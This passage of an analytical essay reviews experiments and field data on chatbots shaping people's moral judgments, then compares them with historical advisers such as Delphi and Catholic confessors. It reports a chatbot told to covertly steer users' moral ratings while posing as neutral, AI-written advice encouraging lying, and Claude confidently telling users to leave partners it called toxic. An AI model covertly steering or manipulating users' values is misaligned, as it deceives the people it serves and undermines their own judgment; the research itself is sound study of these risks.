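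A second experiment looked for effects on other questions. It randomly assigned 274 Americans to judge the dilemmas with one of the two chatbots or alone, then asked for their views on 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, the death penalty, compulsory vaccination and a ban on most private gun ownership. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those who talked to the deontological one scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological leaning, and those who talked to the utilitarian one scored 0.67 higher on utilitarian leaning.

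The policy results are weaker than they first appear. Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological chatbot raised people's deontological leanings, which in turn lowered their support for 10 of the 11 policies and their willingness to vote for all 11, by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on seven-point scales. Because the policies have no common political direction, the researchers suggest that people had become more cautious about approving anything that might be morally wrong. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy.

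These are indirect effects, calculated by multiplying the chatbot's effect on a moral leaning by the association between that leaning and opinions about a policy. Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of only the chatbot's effect on the leaning. If some people tend to say no both to harmful acts in dilemmas and to new laws, the calculation will yield an effect on policy views even if the chatbot didn't change those views. The paper's main text doesn't report whether people who had talked to the deontological chatbot opposed the policies more than people who hadn't talked to a chatbot.

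### Whether covert steering lasts

In the experiments so far, the chatbots argued fairly openly for a position, but Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested one that concealed its aim. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 to 9. One event was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. It discussed the event in four rounds and something neutral, such as whether cats are better than dogs, in the other four. They then rated the event again, and 47 of them gave a third rating about two weeks later.

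The chatbot had instructions to act as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and never to reveal which way it was guiding the user. If the user's first rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it by bringing up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person or the chance to put things right. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it by emphasizing foreseeable harm and neglected duties. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random.

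People's moral ratings shifted in the direction the chatbot argued for. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later, though only 26 people contributed to that comparison. Average ratings hardly changed after neutral chats. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects persisted and even grew.

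Regression to the mean complicates that conclusion. Ratings depend partly on mood and chance. Someone whose usual view of the manager is about a 6.8 might press 7 or 8 on a particular day, and their later rating will tend to be lower even if nobody has talked to them. Extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle, and because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle too, this drift looks like successful persuasion. The overall average in the neutral rounds doesn't reveal the drift, because high ratings that move down cancel out low ratings that move up.

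The researchers saw the problem and split the neutral rounds into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Five minutes later, neither kind had moved significantly, while the steered ratings had. The immediate effect is therefore probably real. (Some of it could come from spending five minutes thinking about the event, which might soften an extreme view whatever the chatbot argued.)

The study is much stronger evidence that a covert chatbot can shift a moral judgment briefly than that the shift lasts two weeks. Between the second and third ratings, the neutral ratings that had begun above 5 fell significantly, while the steered ones stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues interpret the steady steered ratings as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But if the neutral ratings were falling towards the steered ones, the gap between them was shrinking. The size of the gap after two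 weeks is what matters, and the check doesn't show it because it compares only the second and third ratings.

The evidence that people didn't notice the steering is also weaker than the paper suggests. Participants rated the steering chatbot and the neutral one as equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer that they were unaware of the influence. But it isn't clear what it means for a chat about cats and dogs to be convincing, and a person can like an adviser while knowing that it is trying to influence them. A more direct test would have been to ask participants afterwards whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds, and in which direction.

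The chatbot had a small overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers right after the conversations, but the effect was gone two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for leniency, people judged the acts less immoral but didn't want significantly milder punishments. If a shift in moral judgment doesn't change people's views on a question as closely related as punishment, it may not change their behaviour either.

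*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of robot advisers in military decisions, also found less durable effects. The robots swayed people's choices as much as human advisers did, but the shift was temporary, and people often returned towards their original preference when they received different advice. The study concludes that isolated recommendations are unlikely to change anyone's moral priorities permanently. This is broadly compatible with Lyu and colleagues' results, because their participants heard an hour of consistent argument from one side and none from the other.

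### From judgment to conduct

Answering a trolley problem has no real consequences for the person answering. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) measured something closer to conduct by having 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result. Each point reported was worth 50p, up to £3 for a six, although only a tenth of participants were paid for their roll. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest reports should average 3.5, so the researchers could estimate how much a group lied.

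Before reporting, most participants read short advice encouraging either honesty or dishonesty. People wrote some of the advice, and GPT-J, a small language model that predates ChatGPT, generated the rest. A comparison group received no advice. The table gives the average report when participants knew only that the adviser was equally likely to be a person or an AI.

| Advice | Average report |
|---|---|
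| None | 3.98 |
| AI advice to be honest | 4.00 |
| Human advice to be honest | 3.92 |
| AI advice to be dishonest | 4.59 |
| Human advice to be dishonest | 4.58 |

People lied somewhat without advice and a good deal more after dishonest AI advice, which raised the share who reported rolling a six from 21% to 32%. Advice to be honest had no effect. Telling participants that an AI had written the advice made no difference either, and their average reported roll after dishonest advice was 4.61. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), an earlier report with 1,572 participants, had the same result.

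The result was probably lopsided because the dishonest advice gave people an excuse for something they already wanted to do. People who read it rated over-reporting as more common, acceptable and justifiable than people who read the honest advice did. They still accepted most of the responsibility, rating it at about 28 on a scale from 0 (entirely their own) to 100 (entirely the adviser's).

If this pattern extends to other choices, the harm from bad advice is greater than the benefit from good advice. A chatbot that excused Dana from an unpleasant phone call might influence her more than one that urged her to make it, even without flattering her. But the experiment involved only die rolls and a few pounds. Many people who would report a four as a six wouldn't falsify an invoice, and the participants hadn't asked for advice.

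People do not ignore chatbots when they act, at least when the advice is convenient and the stakes are low. The result therefore weakens the hopeful argument that chatbots affect only the moral judgments people give in surveys.

### Moral verdicts in real conversations

Experiments show how advice can affect people's moral judgments, but not how often it does so outside the laboratory. In the largest field study, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models classified the conversations, and the researchers worked from statistics and summaries rather than the conversations themselves.

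The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each. For value judgments, they rated the potential as moderate if a user regularly treated Claude as the arbiter of right and wrong ("tell me if I'm a good person") and severe if the user systematically handed over moral judgment ("I only trust your ethical guidance").

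Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, where moral questions are likely to come up, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

The researchers then grouped 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgments, about half a percent of the total. In one group, which concerned romantic relationships, Claude called people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users whether to leave them. Users repeatedly asked whether they were wrong, rarely objected and seldom gave reasoning of their own. Some of this is expected, because the researchers had selected conversations in which people handed over their judgment. The more informative finding is that Claude so often gave confident verdicts on partners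 who weren't there to reply.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions out of line with their values in 0.018%, or about 270 conversations. In one cluster of roughly 50 cases, people sent partners, relatives or exes messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The study found no cases of actual harm involving value judgments.

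The study found no distorted value judgments in 1.5 million conversations, which would be strong evidence against the fourth premise if its method could reliably detect them. But the method could detect one only if the user recognised it and told Claude so in the same conversation. People who regret sending a message may do so within minutes, when the reply arrives. But someone who wrongly comes to believe that her husband is abusive has no reason to go back and complain, because she thinks she has learned something. The study's summaries describe users who ended relationships based on Claude's moral descriptions of their partners, but the study counted none of these as distorted value judgments.

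A record of someone agreeing with a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot changed their mind, because we don't know what they would have thought without it. Some of the users' partners presumably were abusive, and some users had probably decided to leave before they opened the app. The field data therefore can't confirm or rule out the effects found in experiments. They do show that a small share of people use Claude in a way that would make such effects likely. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs-up ratings more often than average.

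### What the effects amount to

The fourth premise holds for judgments made soon after the advice. One-sided advice from a chatbot probably changes the answers of between one in twelve and one in three people on a hard dilemma. The low estimate assumes that the advice had no effect on anyone Krügel and colleagues excluded, and the high estimate assumes that the chatbot caused every reversal in Tamura and colleagues' study. The share would surely be lower for questions on which people have firm views. Ikeda's studies found that decisions based on negative emotions were resistant to advice, and other failed attempts to sway people may not have been published.

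Nearly every study that included a human adviser found that the chatbot influenced people about as much as the human did, or somewhat less. This is a reason to doubt that chatbots have any special power over people's moral judgments. The risk doesn't depend on such power, though, because a chatbot can give the same bad advice to far more people than a friend can.

The evidence for a lasting change comes mainly from Lyu and colleagues, and it covers two weeks and dilemmas that people had already discussed. Two weeks is longer than a passing mood lasts, but a moral outlook forms over years, and other people keep influencing it. Someone facing a moral decision may talk to family, see how a friend is doing, or waver before deciding. Any of this could undo the chatbot's influence, or strengthen it if the person goes back to the same chatbot each time.

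No experiment has yet randomly varied the advice people get from a chatbot about a serious moral decision of their own and then followed them for months, partly because it would be unethical to nudge people into leaving a marriage or hiding a crime. Researchers could instead recruit people who are torn over a choice where either option is acceptable, such as whether to lend money to a brother or whether to confront a colleague. They could vary which considerations the chatbot mentions first, then find out later what people did and whether they still thought it was right.

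## How individual answers could add up to effects on a society

If a chatbot gives Dana bad advice, it harms her and perhaps her friend. The argument's fifth premise is that small pushes on many people add up to effects on a society because those people share a few advisers. Whether they do depends mostly on how consistently the pushes go in the same direction.

### Why shared errors don't cancel

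Suppose 10,000 people face a choice like Dana's, and a chatbot pushes each of them a little towards telling or towards silence. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the pushes (roughly, their typical size) and $r$ the correlation between any two people's pushes. If neither direction is more likely in advance, the average push across $n$ people has the variance

$$\frac{s^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}$$

When the correlation $r$ is 0, the standard deviation of the average across 10,000 people is only $0.01s$, because the pushes nearly all cancel. When $r$ is 0.1, it is about $0.32s$, or 32 times as large. Adding more people hardly helps, since the standard deviation never falls below $s\sqrt{r}$. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of 10,000 people varies about as much as the average of ten people whose pushes are unrelated.

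Chance differences between replies add nothing to the correlation, whereas a shared system prompt or shared training does.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that when ten copies of one model made forecasts, their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, so the group was equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than one copy alone, which got 70.2% right. Dana could run into the same problem if she asked three friends who had each asked ChatGPT. She would learn little more from their agreement than from one friend's answer.

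Using rival chatbots may not fix this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people. The 0.77 figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because when something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would also have perfectly correlated errors.

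Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that this is a general difficulty. When they allowed for some questions being harder than others, much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and some of it reversed. But when they analysed only OpenAI's models, the shared mistakes looked like the result of hard questions, and the excess agreement appeared only after they added other companies' models.

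Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The study detected no influence, but it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The site's forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them, unlike someone who asks a chatbot for moral advice because she is stuck.

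### A rough estimate of reach

How many people could a shared push affect? One estimate multiplies three numbers:

- **Users:** 1.2 billion a week. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives this as the company's "collective" total, so it may include products other than ChatGPT.
- **Share who ask a moral question in a given week:** 1%. This is a guess.
- **Net shift:** 2 in 100 of those who ask. This is also a guess. It means that, for every 100 people, two more end up on the favoured side than would have without the push.

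The result is 240,000 people a week. Because the estimate is a simple product, doubling any input doubles it.

| Change to one assumption | People shifted in a week |
|---|---|
| None | 240,000 |
| 0.2% ask a moral question | 48,000 |
| 5% ask a moral question | 1,200,000 |
| Net shift of 1 in 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Net shift of 10 in 100 | 1,200,000 |
| Pushes in opposite directions balance | 0 |

The net shift in a society would usually be smaller than the gaps found in laboratory experiments, because real steering would seldom reverse every answer. Krügel and colleagues found a gap of 38 points on the bridge dilemma between people who all received one verdict and people who all received the opposite one. If steering raised the share of people told to keep quiet from 50% to 60%, only a tenth of the answers would change, and the expected shift would be a tenth of the gap, or 3.8 points. If the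 advice had no effect on the people the study excluded, the gap was about 16 points and the shift would be 1.6. A guess of 2 in 100 is therefore reasonable for steering of that strength, provided that people respond to advice about their own lives as they do to advice about trolley dilemmas.

A net figure also leaves out changes that offset each other. If the chatbot moves 11 people in 100 towards telling and 9 towards silence, the net shift is 2, although 20 people have changed their minds. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly one, because many of the same people ask again and some of the shifts fade. And if the 240,000 people asked about 240,000 unrelated problems, public opinion would not have changed on any particular issue. The effect on a society would be noticeable only if the answers pushed people in a common direction, such as towards valuing loyalty over honesty.

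### Narrower moral views

A chatbot that many people consult for moral advice could narrow the range of moral views, concentrate power over people's values, weaken their moral skills and blur who is responsible for what they do. Of these harms, only the concentration of power requires someone to steer the chatbot's answers deliberately.

Views could narrow even if the chatbot gives better advice than people would give themselves. With the earlier invented error rates, 20% for people judging alone and 10% for a chatbot, each person does better by following the chatbot. But if 1,000 people judge independently, the majority is almost always right, so those who are wrong have others to learn from. If they all follow the chatbot, they are all wrong together on one question in ten. (People's own moral mistakes aren't independent either, as the long acceptance of slavery shows, so the real loss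 would be smaller.)

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising this problem, called algorithmic monoculture, in 2021. They showed that society can be worse off when everyone uses the same scoring rule than when everyone makes noisier, independent judgments, even if the rule looks like the best choice to each decision-maker.

Chatbots seem to have similar values overall. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, half of them American and half Chinese, multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts. Each action offered as an answer stood for a different value, such as security or benevolence. The researchers counted how often each model chose each of ten values and compared the results. The correlation was at least 0.99 for every pair of models, while for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part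 of that difference is noise, because the 47 people answered only about 110 questions each and most of the models answered all 15,000, in five wordings.

The models' average profile also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average person's. If everyone adopted such a model's values, the variety in people's values would disappear, even though the average might not change. The reach estimate would not include this loss, because it counts only net shifts.

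*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found a similar narrowing in the reasons that models give. It compared models' judgments of 1,618 Reddit dilemmas with 51,776 judgments by people. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all their mentions of values, while people's top ten made up 35.2%. The two lists shared nine values, including autonomy, which accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The models' verdicts matched people's well where people agreed with one another and poorly where they were divided. A crowd of commenters will naturally be more varied than a handful of models, but the comparison is still fair if the models are replacing the crowd.

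Religion is a more specific example. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and honesty to 27 models, and only about 8% of the answers mentioned religion. The researchers also asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect answers to such questions to mention religion. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports that people expected this 45% to 59% of the time, depending on the topic, while models did it 5% to 16% of the time.

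The true gap is probably smaller. The researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people and models. One of those was "How old is the universe?", which a model can reasonably answer without mentioning religion. The scoring may also have been strict, because the paper's example of an answer with no religious content suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor".

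Even so, if Dana's friend is a believer deciding whether to forgive her husband, an answer that recommends a therapist and a long talk, but never her priest, leaves out what she might consider most important. The omission may be unintentional. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the principles that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, and suspect that the omission emerged from training. According to Brigham Young University (BYU), which led the research, nearly every model also leaned towards Catholicism and away from Jehovah's Witnesses when people asked about converting. It seems unlikely that several rival companies chose that pattern.

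A narrower range of moral views can be a good thing, as with the wide agreement today that slavery is wrong. Narrowing does more harm on questions with several reasonable answers, and on questions where the common answer is wrong and a dissenting minority might have corrected it.

### Power over values

Whoever controls a popular chatbot can change the influence it has on all its users in common. Lyu and colleagues, whose deontological and utilitarian chatbots shifted people's moral leanings, describe a "design paradox" in which companies build moral principles into a chatbot to restrain its behaviour, but the same principles may then influence the people who talk to it. Leaving the principles out wouldn't solve this, because the model would still pick up moral opinions from its training text.

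Steered answers could have a modest effect on any one public question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country of 50 million adults votes on assisted dying, 10% of them ask the same chatbot whether it is wrong, and the chatbot's owner shifts the views of 2% of those who ask. That is 100,000 people, or 0.2% of adults. If they all vote and all switch sides, the margin changes by 0.4 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close vote. Steering answers on many issues over several years could have a larger effect, but it would also give outsiders more time to detect it. No company is known to have done this.

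### Loss of moral skill

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2015) compared moral skills to those of machinists, whose practical knowledge lost its economic value when factories automated their work. New technologies might similarly weaken moral skills, which Vallor considers essential for practical wisdom and good character. Vallor's examples were automated weapons, new media and social robots rather than chatbots. Vallor also thought technology could improve moral skills, though market and cultural forces weren't pushing it in that direction.

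*Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) argues that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing the right traits. Chatbots could do both. If a church drops its counselling evening because its members now ask ChatGPT, even members who never use a chatbot lose a place to practise ethical skills.

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual and narrative work. The closest experiments concern arithmetic and reading. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three trials with 1,222 people. In the second, some participants had an AI assistant while they practised fractions, and then lost it without warning. They solved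 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. They also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could have been chance. (The first trial found a larger gap in solving, but its rules for excluding people may have kept more weak students in the AI group.)

People who said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers solved 65% of the last problems, while those who had used it for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain the gap. People who ask chatbots to judge something nearly always ask for a verdict rather than considerations, which is worrying if the same pattern holds for moral questions.

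A quarter of an hour of fractions is very different from losing one's moral judgment, though. Dana practises moral judgment whenever she deals with her friends, her colleagues or her mother, and she won't stop because she occasionally asks a chatbot a question. The risk is more plausible for someone who asks about every quarrel, or for a teenager who is still learning to make moral judgments. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the confidence of the answers matters too. People's reactions to a coin flip tend to show what they already wanted, so a coin can help someone work out her own view, whereas a specific and confident answer leaves her less to work out.

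If many people lost some of their skill at moral judgment, they would catch fewer steered answers and give one another worse advice. The other risks would then grow, even though nobody had intended the loss.

### Who is responsible for following the advice

Suppose the chatbot tells Dana to wait, she waits, and her friend buys the house. When the friend finds out, Dana says she asked ChatGPT and it told her not to interfere. OpenAI would presumably reply that the decision was Dana's. The friend may find that nobody fully accepts the blame.

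This doesn't make Dana less responsible, because blame isn't a fixed amount that people divide between them. Two people who push a car off a cliff together can each be fully to blame. The danger is that Dana *feels* less responsible, and so apologises less readily or takes less care next time.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that people who hand over their judgments may feel less ownership of them, but say the effects of this are unclear. In the die-rolling experiment by Leib and colleagues, people who received dishonest advice still accepted most of the responsibility for what they reported. That is somewhat reassuring, but admitting to a small lie about a die is easier than admitting to failing a friend. It could become unclear who is responsible even without steering, and hidden steering would make this worse because Dana couldn't name the person who had influenced her.

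### Competition, firm views and possible benefits

There is evidence that chatbots from different companies don't all give the same moral advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. Kirgis (2025) found in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* that models rely on different moral foundations, and that the differences grow as models become more capable.

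These findings and the near-identical value profiles that Huang, Qin and colleagues reported could both be right, because a profile records only how often a model favours each value overall. Two models could each favour honesty in 15% of cases, but in different cases, and so give Dana opposite advice. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found strong overall agreement between five recent models across 100 scenarios (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the models agreed much less on hard cases than on easy ones. Competition may therefore offer the most variety on hard cases, where a second opinion is most useful.

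But variety helps only people who use different chatbots. When ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said people spent four times as long on it as on all other AI apps combined. By that measure, two randomly chosen hours of use would both be on ChatGPT about 64% of the time. Even if rival chatbots' errors were unrelated, competition would reduce the correlation between users' errors by only about a third. ChatGPT's different models and its memory of each user should reduce that correlation further.

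Firm views also provide some protection, though people who hold them seldom ask for advice. One of Venerina and colleagues' participants described rereading the question after the AI gave the opposite answer, and deciding that their own answer was more moral. But another agreed that the AI knew more about morality than they did.

Some pushes cancel out because people ask opposite questions. Suppose a lean towards "no" changes 10 answers in 100, always against the option the question names. If half of the people in Dana's position ask "Should I tell her?" and half ask "Should I keep quiet?", there is no net effect. If 60 in 100 ask the first question and 40 ask the second, six answers change in favour of silence and four in favour of telling, a net shift of two answers in 100. A bias towards inaction doesn't cancel out, because it favours silence whichever question people ask.

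A shared adviser can also do good on a large scale. In experiments from 2024, conversations with an AI greatly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories they had found convincing. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, investigated why in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The effect largely survived when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the exchange as a debate, and when they replaced the conversation with a single message. It shrank substantially only when they instructed the AI to persuade without facts or arguments, so people seem to have responded to the evidence rather than to the AI's manner.

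Correcting false beliefs could improve the moral judgments that rest on them. Someone who thinks a neighbour belongs to a secret plot may treat him better after learning there is no plot. If many people drop the same false belief, their errors become less correlated, which is the opposite of the effect described in the fifth premise.

The same ability can mislead people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that an AI arguing for conspiracy theories was not inherently less persuasive than one arguing against them. A later correction could reverse the damage, and instructing the AI to give only accurate information greatly reduced it. That instruction would help with the factual part of Dana's question, such as what happens to the house in a divorce, but much less with whether she owes her friend the truth.

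The fifth premise is plausible but unproven. The models are similar enough, and ChatGPT has a large enough share of use, that a bias built into training could affect many people in the same way. But nobody has yet measured a change in a whole population's moral views and traced it to chatbots. A net shift of around 2 in 100 would be hard to distinguish from changes with other causes.

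## How earlier moral advisers gained influence and what restrained them

Large numbers of people shared moral advisers long before chatbots. Greek cities sent their questions to the same oracle, Catholics in many countries confessed under the same rules, and tens of millions of Americans read the same two newspaper columnists. The checks on these advisers were often slow and sometimes failed. The argument's sixth premise, that these checks are weak for chatbots, depends on the assumption that they worked for earlier advisers.

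### A corrupt answer at Delphi

Sparta had two kings at a time, and around 491 BC one of them, Cleomenes, wanted to get rid of the other, Demaratus. Demaratus's enemies claimed he wasn't the son of the previous king, Ariston. The Spartans couldn't agree, so they asked the oracle at Delphi, where a priestess gave answers on behalf of the god Apollo.

Herodotus writes in *Histories* that Cleomenes had already won over Cobon, an influential man at Delphi, who persuaded the priestess, Periallus, to give the answer Cleomenes wanted, that Demaratus was not Ariston's son. Demaratus lost the kingship and, Herodotus adds, later went into exile among the Medes. Herodotus doesn't mention money in this passage, but Pausanias, writing some six centuries later, says in *Description of Greece* that Cleomenes bribed the priestess.

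Herodotus reports that the plot came to light later, without explaining how. Cobon had to leave Delphi and Periallus lost her position. The envoys could hardly have detected the fraud from the answer, since a corrupt "no" sounds the same as an honest one. But at least three people knew about it, and any of them could have talked. Someone who secretly edits a system prompt may also have colleagues who know, and the edit may leave a written record. However, Cleomenes got only one false answer and would have needed Cobon's help again to get another, whereas an edited prompt keeps affecting answers until somebody removes it.

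Although the Spartans had asked about a fact rather than a moral question, their case shows that an adviser can seem to have no stake in a dispute when someone with a large stake is behind the answer. In Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari argue that oracles get part of their authority from obscurity. Many kinds of divination use chance, such as opening the Bible at random, and nobody can explain how the result bears on the question, so the answer seems disinterested. Keane and Tewari think people trust chatbots partly for the same reason. They mention Ask Delphi, a 2021 website where an AI judged moral questions. It received three million queries within a few weeks, although its designers said they didn't intend it to be a moral authority.

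Cheng and colleagues contrast chatbots with traditional oracles, which they describe as indifferent to the person asking. That is true of a coin or a pack of tarot cards, but not always of a priestess who had to live among influential people at Delphi.

### Confessors and convenient opinions

Catholic confession gave ordinary people moral advice far more regularly than Delphi did. Penitents described their sins in private, and the priest judged how serious the sins were and decided whether to grant absolution. To help priests with difficult cases, theologians wrote manuals that applied general rules to particular situations, a method called casuistry. For example, the Gospel tells people to give their surplus to the poor, but a rich man might ask whether money saved to improve his family's position counts as surplus.

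The manuals often gave conflicting advice. Probabilism was a doctrine about what to do in such cases, and it used "probable" to mean something like "respectable" rather than "more likely than not". A Jesuit explains the doctrine in Pascal's *The Provincial Letters*, a series of pamphlets from 1656 and 1657.

1. An opinion is probable if it rests on reasons of some weight.
2. A learned and serious author wouldn't hold an opinion without such reasons.
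3. A single author of this kind can therefore make an opinion probable.
4. When two such authors disagree, both opinions are probable.
5. A person may act on either with a clear conscience, even on the one they think less probable.

Pascal's narrator asks how to choose between contrary opinions. The Jesuit replies that a person should follow "the opinion which suits him best".

Pascal invented this Jesuit to mock him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blaise Pascal (1623–1662)* calls the letters a satirical attack on Jesuit casuistry and a defence of Jansenism, a rival movement within the Church. The letters aren't a fair guide to what confessors typically told penitents. But the character repeatedly quotes real authors by name, and the pope later condemned several of the quoted opinions.

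Sanchez, one of those authors, defends the third step with an argument that resembles Sliwa's defence of moral testimony. He asks why a learned man's word should count for less on a moral question if it can convince us that something happened in Rome. The comparison is reasonable, though Pascal's narrator calls it odd. The problem is the fifth step. Sliwa's schoolgirl asks a sensible friend about bullying because she wants to know the answer, whereas a penitent who searches the manuals for the one author who permits what he already wants to do is looking for permission rather than trying to find out whether it is right.

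Someone who can choose among enough authors will probably find one who permits the act. If each author independently has only a 20% chance of permitting it, the chance that at least one of ten does is 89%.

Rewording a question for a chatbot until it gives the answer the asker wants has the same effect. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, retelling a quarrel from another point of view changed 24% of the verdicts. If each retelling independently had a 24% chance of changing the verdict, four retellings would produce at least one different verdict 67% of the time. The real figure must be lower, because a verdict that stays the same after one retelling is more likely to stay the same after the next, and not every change would favour the asker. Still, Dana can try four versions in a few minutes without needing a library or Latin.

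Dana may also do it without noticing, whereas the penitent knows that he is passing over the strict authors. If a chatbot tells her that she was wrong to keep quiet, she might add that her friend had been under a lot of stress and ask again. She might sincerely believe that she is only explaining herself better, and sometimes she would be right.

Pascal also mocks casuists for reinterpreting the words of rules. Pope Gregory XIV had ruled that assassins couldn't take sanctuary in churches. According to Pascal's Jesuit, his authorities took "assassin" to mean someone paid to kill, so a man who murdered treacherously as a favour to a friend could still take refuge.

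### The condemnation of 1679

On 2 March 1679, Pope Innocent XI condemned 65 propositions as "at least scandalous and pernicious in practice". A Latin text and an English translation appeared in London that year as *A Decree Made at Rome, The Second of March, 1679*. The third proposition held that people always act prudently when they rely on a probable opinion, however slight its support. Others closely match opinions that Pascal had quoted, such as the claims that hardly anyone, even a king, has a surplus to give away and that people may deliberately seek out an occasion of sin for some benefit. The pope also condemned the view that someone may swear he didn't do something he did, if he silently means something else.

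Anyone who defended or published the propositions was automatically excommunicated, and only the pope could lift the penalty unless the person was dying. But Innocent left probabilism in place. He condemned relying on *slight* support, and people could still follow opinions that were better supported.

In a hostile preface to the English edition, the writer complains that French clergy had first protested to Rome more than twenty years earlier, and that confessors had since passed these opinions on to large numbers of people. The writer also objects that the pope called the opinions harmful in practice rather than evil in themselves, which would let him grant exceptions. This second complaint may be uncharitable, since the writer wanted to discredit the Catholic Church. The complaint about the delay is harder to dismiss, because 23 years passed between Pascal's first letters and the decree.

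The Church regulated the setting of confession as well as its content. *Denzinger*, a standard collection of Catholic doctrine, includes a 1602 ruling that people may not confess by letter or messenger to an absent priest. Documenta Catholica Omnia's *Magisterio de Alejandro VII* records a 1661 Holy Office ruling that penitents must report a confessor who solicited them for sex, however minor the incident seemed. The need for this rule shows that private advice from a trained and supervised priest was not always safe. The rule also relied on victims to report a priest who knew their secrets.

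### Catholic bishops and the Nazi vote

Rules for clergy don't show how much influence clergy had. Economists have estimated it in a few cases, but those cases concern votes and births more than private moral dilemmas.

After the Nazi Party's success in the September 1930 election, Germany's Catholic bishops forbade Catholics to join or vote for it, and threatened to excommunicate those who disobeyed. *Elite Influence?* (Spenkuch and Tillmann, 2014) estimated that Catholics were about 28 percentage points less likely than Protestants to vote Nazi in November 1932, when the party won 33.1% of the overall vote.

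Catholic regions also differed in their farms, towns and incomes, so a simple comparison could mislead. The researchers therefore used the choices German princes made under the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, which let each prince choose the religion of his subjects. Those choices still largely determined which areas were Catholic in 1932. If they affected votes only through religion, researchers can use them to isolate its effect. Nobody can test that assumption fully, but the researchers calculated that Catholicism would still have had a significant effect unless the princes' choices had changed the Nazi vote in some other way by more than about 12.5 points.

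This shows that religion mattered, but it doesn't isolate the bishops' influence. Better evidence of that comes from 138 "brown priests" who openly sympathised with the Nazis. In villages within ten kilometres of one, the gap in Nazi support between Catholics and Protestants in 1933 was at least 10 points smaller. The same villages had shown no such difference in 1924, so Catholics there hadn't simply always liked the Nazis. They might still have warmed to the party later for other reasons and encouraged their priest to speak up. Spenkuch and Tillmann (2017) add in *Who voted (and didn’t) for Hitler, and why?* that ordinary Catholics' resistance crumbled when the bishops dropped their opposition and took a position favourable to Hitler.

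Catholics' own religious commitments could also explain some of the pattern. Becker and Voth (2023), in *From the Death of God to the Rise of Hitler*, found that the Nazis did better where Christianity had only shallow roots, a difference they trace back to the Middle Ages. Perhaps some Catholics would have resisted without instructions.

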